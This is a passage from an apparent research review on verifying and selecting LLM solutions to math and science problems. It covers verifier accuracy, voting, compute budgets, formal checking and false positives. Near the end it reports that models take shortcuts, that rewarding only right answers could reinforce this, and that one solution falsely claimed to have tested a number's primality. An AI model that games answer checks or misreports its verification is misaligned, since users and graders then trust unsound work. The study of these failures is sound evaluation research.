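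Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a reasoning model specifically to verify. They drew 16 solutions to each training problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. The verifier reasoned about one solution at a time and gave a verdict, earning a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. Shi and Jin removed problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because a verifier can get those right by judging how hard the problem is. Leaving them in made the trained verifier less accurate. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions rose from 62.5% to 94.5% as the verifier learned to reason at greater length. (They also used that exam to decide which version of the model to keep.)

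The main test used the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Shi and Jin drew 256 solutions to each problem from the same 32-billion-parameter solver and collected 64 verdicts from Heimdall on every solution. A single solution was right 54.2% of the time, and 28 problems had at least one correct solution among the 256. Majority voting levelled off at 21 problems (70%), while Heimdall's choices were right on 25.

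Four of those 28 pools held exactly one correct solution, and Heimdall found it in only one of the four. The three misses account for the whole gap to coverage, so Heimdall must have been right on all 24 problems with two or more correct solutions, including three where the vote was wrong. These numbers are tiny, but few experiments have tested a verifier on solutions this rare.

The only solution Heimdall found was to a problem about a sequence of fractions, each computed from the one before. The problem asks for the numerator plus the denominator of the 2,025th term, modulo 1,000. Heimdall rederived the solution's rules for the numerators and denominators, then tested them on an early term. The three problems it failed involve spatial reasoning, and Shi and Jin write that the model they built Heimdall from is weak at this. A verifier may therefore have trouble with the same kinds of problem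 as a solver. Heimdall's success on the sequence problem would be better evidence that it can recognize a correct solution if it were shown to be unable to solve the problem unaided.

Heimdall's selection rule is called pessimistic verification, like the one Montgomery and colleagues tested, but it treats rare answers far more gently. For N solutions with M verdicts each, an answer that n solutions share has the value

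average verdict − 0.1 × ln(NM) / (nM + 1).

If only one of 256 solutions reaches an answer, Heimdall's rule subtracts 0.28 from that answer's score when each solution gets one verdict, and 0.015 when each gets 64. The penalty falls because it depends on the number of verdicts the answer has received as well as the number of solutions that reached it. Montgomery and colleagues' rule would subtract 1.39 in both cases, leaving the answer below zero even if its score were perfect. Under Heimdall's rule, the answer 601, which only one Gemini solution reached, would have won easily with its 50 checks.

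Answer counts still matter because the rule averages the verdicts on all solutions that share an answer, so one overrated solution can't make a popular wrong answer win. Shi and Jin found that their rule beat choosing the highest-scoring solution, both when there were few verdicts and when the pool of solutions was large. The averaging neither helps nor hurts a correct solution that no other solution agrees with.

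Heimdall was also about 90% accurate at judging solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its training data included no solutions from either model. With 64 solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached 93.0% on AIME 2025.

### When another check repeats the mistake

Heimdall judged each solution up to 64 times and took the majority verdict. Its accuracy rose with more verdicts, then levelled off at about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025, because the remaining errors were ones it made consistently.

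Iyengar gives each solution an acceptance rate q, the chance that one call to a judge accepts it. As the number of calls grows, a majority of the verdicts almost always accepts a solution with q above one half and rejects a solution with q below it. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates with one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates with a majority of k calls. Then k calls lower the highest precision the user can reach exactly when

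Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false accepts by more than it multiplies true accepts.

Suppose each judge call accepts any correct solution with probability 0.9. Of the wrong solutions, 40% contain a convincing mistake that 60% of calls accept, and every call rejects the rest. A single call then accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 24% of the wrong ones, while a majority vote over many calls accepts all of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If 1% of solutions are correct, switching from a single call to the majority vote lowers precision from 3.6% to 2.5%.

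The MATH-500 judges came close to this. They accept a third of the wrong answers by at least six votes to two, but would do so for only about 15% if they erred independently at their average rate. Iyengar treated a call to a randomly chosen judge as one check and compared one call with a majority vote of nine. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and the share of correct answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026, so the condition barely holds. Using nine calls lowered the attainable precision on 61% of the problems, but the average attainable precision hardly changed, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points.

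On GPQA, calling the judge nine times cut false accepts by a quarter and raised true accepts by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64. Repeated calls can remove random errors, so whether they help depends on how many of a judge's errors are random.

Zhao's group and Heimdall average the verifier's verdicts, so a solution accepted in 60% of checks scores 0.6 instead of being marked correct. With more checks, the average approaches q, the probability that the verifier accepts the solution. If the popular mistake has a higher q than the correct solution, more checks will not correct the ranking.

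### Combining weak verifiers

Different verifiers might make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges with up to 72 billion parameters. Averaging their scores works poorly because some are much less accurate than others, so Weaver weights each one using very few labeled answers.

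It turns every score into an accept or a reject and assumes that the verifiers err independently once it is known whether a solution is correct. Let π be the share of all samples that are correct, which a small labeled set provides. Let tᵢ and fᵢ be verifier i's true-accept and false-accept rates. Then

chance that i accepts = πtᵢ + (1 − π)fᵢ

chance that i and j both accept = πtᵢtⱼ + (1 − π)fᵢfⱼ.

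Weaver can count the left-hand sides without an answer key. Three verifiers give six such equations for six unknown rates. With 33 verifiers, Weaver estimates the rates by fitting all the equations as closely as possible. It then combines the verdicts using Bayes' rule. An accept from verifier i multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by tᵢ/fᵢ, and a reject multiplies them by (1 − tᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ).

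If verifiers made their mistakes independently, many weak ones could combine into a very strong one. When the average MATH-500 judge accepts a solution, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of only 1.8. If twelve independent judges all accepted it, the odds would rise by a factor of more than 1,000, enough for 90% of accepted solutions to be correct even when only 1% of all solutions are. If the judges share mistakes, the increase may be far smaller.

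Weaver's results are much better than a vote's. With 100 samples per question from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, accuracy was as follows, in percent. (MMLU Pro covers many academic subjects.)

| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 75.4 | 41.3 | 71.4 |
| Self-verification, after Zhao's group | 78.1 | 43.1 | 69.5 |
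| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 90.2 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.0 |

Across these tests and a set of college-level questions, the vote averaged 72.2%, Weaver 87.7% and coverage 91.9%. Weaver therefore closed almost four-fifths of the gap between the vote and a perfect selector. The self-verification method, which had done well with Gemini 1.5 Pro, was no better than a single sample here.

The labeled answers come from the test set, and even a small number of them can affect the results. In one comparison, Weaver averaged 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried fitting a separate model to each level of difficulty, measured by the ratio of correct to incorrect samples. A user without an answer key wouldn't know that ratio.

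When Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to pick the highest-scored solution, accuracy was 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA, lower than with a single call to a judge. His GPQA result isn't directly comparable with Weaver's own, because he used solutions from an older Llama model and 646 questions, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference of almost 30 points.

Rare correct solutions are a particular problem for Weaver. It learns which verifiers to trust from how often they agree, and the equations above imply that two verifiers both accept a solution more often than chance would predict by

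π(1 − π)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ).

For two judges like those on MATH-500, this excess is 4.5 percentage points when half of all samples are correct and 0.18 points when 1% are. At 1%, even a slight tendency to share mistakes would outweigh the excess, and Weaver could rate two verifiers as accurate because they make the same errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report trouble on AIMO 2024, an especially difficult dataset where very few samples were correct. They suggest drawing more samples, which would supply more correct solutions but leave π, the fraction of samples that are correct, unchanged.

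### More solutions or more checks?

Checking uses computation that could have gone into drawing more solutions. Singhi and colleagues compared the majority vote with a critique-writing verifier at equal total compute. If a critique is λ times as long as a solution, then drawing S solutions and writing V critiques of each costs as much as

S × (1 + λV)

solutions without critiques. Their fine-tuned verifier wrote critiques twice as long as the solutions. With 32 critiques each, one checked solution therefore cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

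The table shows how much more compute the verifier needed than the vote. In each row, the same model or a fine-tuned version of it wrote the critiques.

| Solver | Test | Compute to match the vote | Best reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double | 256 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
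| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Voting is a better use of a small compute budget than verification. On MATH, voting stops improving at around 128 solutions, and verification becomes worthwhile only with a budget well beyond that.

These are averages over easy and hard problems, and the trade-off is different on a minority-correct problem. If 1% of solutions are correct, many of the wrong ones share the same mistake, and there is enough compute to generate 520 solutions, the vote will almost certainly return the mistake. The same compute is enough to generate and check only eight solutions, which would include a correct one less than 8% of the time. A pool of 100 checked solutions would include one 63% of the time but would take as much compute as 6,500 unchecked ones. Only verification can solve this problem, but most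 of the compute is spent checking wrong solutions 32 times each. Zhao's group cut the compute by about 70% by checking each solution ten times at first and dropping those with an average below 0.2.

Singhi and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, it is best to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of critiques of each. With ten times the compute, the best split had about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques per solution. Iyengar found no fixed rule that worked everywhere. On GPQA, when each judge call counted as much toward the budget as a solution, always using one call scored 2.6 points below the best split, and always using nine scored 3.8 points below it.

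### Running the program

Running a program provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But tests only cover the inputs somebody chose, which is why Stroebl and colleagues found that weak tests limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Iyengar replicated their 2024 work in 2026, reanalysing programs they had released, and found that tests generally accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's. The rank correlation between a model's single-attempt accuracy and its false-accept rate was 0.97 over 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 over ten models on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. He also ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests and found the same ordering.

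A strong model's programs probably fail on unusual cases that a short list of tests leaves out. The HumanEval false-accept rates given earlier were 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. If those rates held on a problem that each model solved 1% of the time, and the tests accepted every correct program, 40% of Vicuna's passing programs would be correct but only 3% of GPT-4o's. A test suite that is good enough for today's model may therefore be too weak for a stronger one, and its passing score can't be raised the way a reward model's can.

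When tests are strict, selection is no longer the main difficulty. The public tests for CodeContests rarely accept wrong programs, yet Iyengar's best policies solved only about 16% of the problems at the largest budget, because the models never generated a correct program for most of them. Tests also let the user stop working on a problem once a program passes, since further attempts don't improve the chance of submitting a correct one. Spending the rest of the budget on problems with no passing program yet raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average.

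(The programs in Ma and Zhang's experiments computed new answers and didn't test the solutions already in the pool.)

### Proofs have no answer to count

A proof written in ordinary prose has no short final answer, so proofs can't be chosen by majority vote, and a verifier can't succeed by favouring the most common answer. It can still be fooled by an argument that looks familiar. Shi and Jin trained Heimdall only on problems with final answers, then tested it on ten olympiad proofs. It accepted both correct proofs and found fault with seven of the eight wrong ones.

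*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system, which NVIDIA entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters: the general release, one fine-tuned on written proofs and critiques, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. Together they write 384 proofs for each problem. Each of the two specialised versions then judges every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. If no proof passes, the models revise the best ones using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds.

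To test the acceptance rule, Moshkov and colleagues took 300 proofs from a trial run on 30 other problems. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the proofs, and only those that received full marks counted as correct.

| Judges | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
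| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialised versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialised versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialised versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Accepting a proof when at least 14 of 16 judgements approved it, instead of requiring all 16, raised the false accept rate from 1.1% to 17%. The looser rule accepted about one more wrong proof for every additional correct one. A unanimous accept multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 17, while an accept under the looser rule multiplies them by only 2.4.

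Requiring unanimity rejects four out of five correct proofs. If the pool were fixed and contained only one correct proof, the system would usually reject that proof. But here a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the models can revise it or submit it at the end if nothing passes. Accepting a wrong proof does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because it ends the search.

Even a factor of 17 would give a precision of only about 15% at a 1% solve rate. The true figure is probably higher, because the 300 proofs included an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring ones, and most wrong proofs in a full pool would be easier to reject.

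A second judge helped because it made different errors from the first. The fine-tuned version alone accepted eight wrong proofs. Eight judgements from the reinforcement-learning version removed six of them, while eight from the general release removed two. Adding the general release to the other two versions removed two more proofs, both of them correct. Two proofs that fell short of full marks passed all 24 judgements, so asking the same three models again would probably not have caught them. One had a minor formal flaw. The other relied on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion.

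The jury may share such blind spots, so the error rates in the table are only as accurate as its grading. At the olympiad, the system's judges and the jury both estimated a score of about 32, two points above the official 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both gave too much credit to proofs that the human graders gave one point each.

### Formal proof checkers

A formal checker such as Lean removes the need for judgement. Its false-accept rate is essentially zero, even for convincing proofs that contain a mistake every language model would make, so precision no longer depends on how rare correct proofs are. If it also accepts every correct proof, the chance of success is the chance that the pool contains one. At a 0.1% solve rate, about 4,600 attempts give a 99% chance of a proof that passes.

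This holds only if the statement is formalised correctly. If the Lean translation leaves out a condition or allows a trivial case, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different, easier theorem. A large pool makes it more likely that some attempt will prove that easier theorem. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but only once per problem, not once per solution. For a problem that asks for a number, the formal statement must also include the proposed answer, so each distinct answer needs its own statement and proof.

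Formal checking also requires the solver to write its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that Lean can't process every mathematical proof, and a model that can explain an argument in prose may be unable to write it formally. Moshkov and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which relied on formal methods, finished one point short of gold at the 2024 IMO, and that models writing ordinary prose reached gold a year later. If a solver finds a prose proof once in 100 attempts but a Lean proof once in 100,000, it needs about a thousand times as many attempts to produce a proof that can be checked reliably.

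## Is a rare right answer reached by valid reasoning?

Lean checks every step of a proof, but most of the experiments described so far counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the answer key. A solution can match the key through a guess, a memorized answer, or two mistakes that cancel out. These false positives matter little on problems that a model usually solves, but they can outnumber the valid solutions on problems it rarely solves.

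### How lucky guesses crowd out valid solutions

Suppose 1% of the samples on a four-option question reason validly and get the right answer, while the other 99% pick an option at random. Then

share of right answers with valid reasoning = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25) = 3.9%.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 samples reach the right answer by valid reasoning, and the rest guess at random among four options, the number per question in GPQA, which several of the experiments above used. About 2,475 of the guesses will be correct, so the measured solve rate will be about 26% and the question won't look very hard.

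Guessing works much less often on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If random guesses are right one time in a thousand, 91% of the right answers in the same example have valid reasoning. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Samples that reason validly | Valid share of right answers, four options | Valid share, 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99.9% |
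| 10% | 31% | 99% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 9% |

Lucky guesses are about as common as valid solutions when the chance of guessing right equals the rate of valid reasoning. With more possible answers, guesses outnumber valid solutions only at lower solve rates, but a very large pool of samples can still contain right answers at those rates. A model that guessed at random on an AIME problem would have a 64% chance of getting at least one right answer in 1,024 samples, and one is enough for the problem to count as solved in coverage.

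A model's guesses aren't spread evenly across possible answers, and it may remember a published answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that jump from invalid or disconnected steps to the correct expression, and considers memorization as one possible explanation. *CHAMP* (2024), a set of competition problems, showed that far fewer solutions were correct throughout than had correct final answers, and warned especially about yes/no questions.

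### What people found when they read the solutions

If a solver writes nonsense and then guesses the answer, checking its solution may be no easier than solving the problem. In the hand-grading mentioned earlier, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three per problem, whose final answers matched the answer key.

| Solve rate | Problems in the test | Solutions graded | Sound | Unsound | Wrong answer key |
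|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the problem with the wrong answer key, 11 of the 12 solutions in the lowest band were sound. So even rare right answers were usually reached by valid reasoning, at least on grade-school problems whose answers are hard to guess. But one failure in 12 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 38%, and the 12 solutions cover only four problems.

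One wrong answer key among 128 problems is less than 1%, but it accounted for a fifth of the lowest band. Wrong keys tend to fall in that band because only mistaken solutions can match them. On such a problem, the majority vote may be right but marked wrong, and a verifier is credited with a "rescue" only if it picks a mistaken solution.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva, reported an earlier check of even rarer successes on harder problems. The researchers graded solutions whose right answer appeared only once in the pool and lost the vote. In 16% of cases the method was plainly wrong, and in 8% the problem required reading a diagram that the model received only as drawing code. Another 16% had minor mistakes, and 16% had correct reasoning but skipped steps.

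The share of false positives was therefore 24% or 40%, depending on whether minor mistakes count. The researchers used a figure of 30% to lower their estimate of the problems that only coverage solved from 41% to 29%. That correction may be too large, because the graders checked only solved problems with a single right answer in the pool, and about 90% of solved problems had more than one.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions by Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models for false positives, which are correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. False positives were more common on harder tests, and drawing more samples did not reduce them. They were also much more common among the solutions that counted toward coverage than among those that best-of-N selected, so counting only valid solutions narrowed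 the gap between the two. Some of the correct answers that reward models failed to select in earlier experiments may therefore have come from flawed solutions that a careful verifier should reject.

Their definition of a false positive includes solutions that jump to the answer without justification. On AIME problems, these solutions were one of the main reasons Llama-3.1-70B had a higher false-positive rate than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They did not test models that reason at length, so the rates may differ for newer solvers.

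But a right answer without a written derivation isn't necessarily a guess. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. They then cut its reasoning short at every point and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. On 18 of the 40 tasks, it hardly changed. In those cases where the reasoning was also too vague for another model to infer the answer, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. A model can therefore solve such tasks without writing down how, which leaves a verifier with little to check.

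### Pass rates that require valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count a sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. If D of G samples meet both conditions, their version of coverage for K samples is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C counts combinations, as in the best-of-k formula, and CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning. Suppose five of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only one of the five reasons validly. Ordinary coverage at 100 samples is 40%, and CoT-Pass@100 is 10%.

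They used this measure in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, adds new ability. The untrained Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on ordinary coverage once both had enough samples, which suggested that it does not. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 samples. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC problems, which the untrained model could often solve with valid reasoning given enough attempts.

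One of the untrained model's lucky answers is to a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and its center at the origin. The problem is to find the largest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. The model's solution wrongly treats the rhombus as a square, which would give 960. A mistake in the coordinates then halves the result to 480, the right answer.

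The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, which checked each solution three times. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if at least one check approved it, if most did, or if all did. They also read cases where a few answers were right but the judge had rejected all the reasoning, and agreed with the rejections they examined.

That inspection gives little evidence of how often the judge accepts flawed reasoning, and a single accepted sample is enough for a problem to count as solved. Suppose a problem has ten lucky answers, each checked three times, and each check independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the answer. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is 96% if any approval is enough, 25% if most checks must approve and 1% if all must. Repeated checks by one model tend to share mistakes, so the chance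 when all three must approve would be higher than 1%.

False approvals would probably favor the untrained model, which guesses more, so they can't easily explain the trained model's lead. False rejections might explain it, because the judge's instructions treated missing steps as errors, which could penalize a model that simply writes less.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers makes valid reasoning more common if valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. But after 400 training steps, when the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, the judge still found fault with about 30% of the solutions that reached the right answer on the typical question.

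### Shortcuts on frontier science questions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models. They define a shortcut as guessing, searching or recalling at the step the problem was meant to test. The problems came from science olympiads and similar sources, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

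| Model | Right answers | Shortcuts among right answers | Right without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first by right answers but third when shortcuts are excluded. GPT-4.1 was right least often and had the highest share of shortcuts, which fits the lucky-guess calculation. Ren and colleagues also report that shortcuts rose from 2.2% of solutions on easy problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, but those figures include solutions with wrong answers.

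Claude Opus 4.7's shortcuts paid off. About 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 42% of its other solutions. If the same held on individual training problems, the condition in Wen and colleagues' proof could fail, and rewarding right answers could reinforce shortcuts. (The two percentages average over different problems, since a model may use shortcuts mainly where answers are easy to check.)

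A shortcut can still be a valid argument. One problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so the correct product proves the answer. In another case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and checked that it fits, but didn't rule out other salts, which left a gap in its argument. Of the two cases, only this one should worry a user who just wants correct answers.

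A panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 audited the solutions by majority vote, with no model judging its own. To check the panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions without seeing the models' verdicts. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of these solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. One solution included the claim that exhaustive testing had shown a number to be prime. An automatic auditor accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

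Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the panel missed shortcuts more often than it raised false flags. That was true in the expert sample, where about a third of the solutions were shortcuts. With the same error rates, false flags would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, and for ten of the eleven models, the panel flagged a smaller share of right answers than that. But the expert sample deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, so the panel may raise fewer false flags on ordinary ones. The true rates among right answers could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

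### Why lenient verifiers score well

False positives also distort verifiers' scores. In the four-option example with 1% valid reasoning, a strict verifier that identifies valid reasoning perfectly and scores all other solutions equally low would accept only 3.9% of the solutions that the answer key marks as correct. Its within-problem AUC would be 0.52, barely above chance. A lenient verifier that checks only whether the solution chose the right option would have a perfect AUC of 1.

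In best-of-10 selection, the strict verifier scores 32% and the lenient one 95%. But the strict verifier more often returns a solution with valid reasoning, 9.6% of the time compared with 3.7% for the lenient one.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *Generative Verifiers*) found signs of this bias while building reward models for Alibaba's Qwen team, as described in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They compared best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven tests, with scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The ProcessBench score is an F1, which is high only if the verifier does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. The first three rows show the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on different step labels.

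| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, labels estimated from continuations | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| 7B, labels from a language-model judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| 7B, human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, outcome scores | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, step scores | 69.3 | 78.3 |

In the first three rows, best-of-8 ranks the reward models in the opposite order from ProcessBench. But their best-of-8 scores differ by at most one point, and the human-labeled set was smaller and covered only MATH problems, so the reversal alone is weak evidence. All three models also scored below the majority vote, which reached 66.2%. The last two rows give stronger evidence, because two reward models with nearly equal best-of-8 accuracy differ by almost 40 points in how well they find errors. The model that finds errors best also has the highest best-of-8 accuracy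 in the table, so strictness doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on ordinary problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models on 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain at least one wrong step. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, the open model Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B identified the error 13.9% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the 7B model trained on human labels and 58.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Every reward model from other developers scored below 30%.

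Some step-scoring models seem to judge mainly the final answer, much like an outcome reward model. For four of them, the lowest step score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score has the most influence when a user multiplies the step scores.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to choose problems whose answers are hard to guess. Ren and colleagues found that shortcuts were least common on PHYBench, a physics test, at 16% of solutions, and most common on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, at 42%. They suggest that a symbolic formula is harder to search for than an integer. But a large answer space doesn't prevent memorization or mistakes that cancel, like those in the rhombus problem.

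A prompt can discourage shortcuts. The strictest one that Ren and colleagues tried told models to plan the derivation first, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if they couldn't finish rigorously. Three models declined 22.5% of the questions under this prompt. Their right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but right answers without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. A milder prompt that explained the grading rule kept right answers at 39.8% and those without a shortcut at 35.1%. In repeated sampling, a stricter prompt could remove many right answers reached by shortcuts, but it might also lose a rare valid one.

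Proof problems have no final answer to guess, but expert graders are expensive and language models can grade too generously, as the olympiad results showed.

Step labels let a verifier learn to reject bad reasoning even when the answer is right. Labels estimated from continuations don't reliably teach this, because they also depend on the answer key. In Zhang and colleagues' main method, a step counts as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the model writing the continuations guesses at random on a four-option question, a wrong step would be labeled correct 90% of the time. With 1,000 equally likely answers, this would happen 0.8% of the time.

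Human labels avoid this problem, and the 7B model trained on them was the best of the three at finding errors, with less than a third as much data. As a cheaper alternative, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model check every step, and kept only the solutions where it and the continuations placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the language model's labels for the full set.

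To test rare successes, people can grade only the solutions that a verifier selected on problems with very low solve rates, instead of the whole pool. If 29 such solutions, each to a different problem, were all valid, the true rate of false positives would be below about 10% with 95% confidence. Graders should check the reasoning without knowing which verifier chose it. GPT-4o and two large open models did poorly at finding false positives in Wang and colleagues' tests, so a language model's approval is a weak substitute for human grading, although newer models may do better.

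The same graders can check the answer keys. Ren and colleagues' experts found that about 3% of the items they sampled had wrong reference answers or impossible statements. A stronger model can help find such items. The faulty GSM8K problem in Brown and colleagues' study was the only one for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the key in 10,000 attempts, although the weaker 8B model sometimes did. A strong model may also fail because a problem is hard, so a person still has to work out the answer before changing the key.
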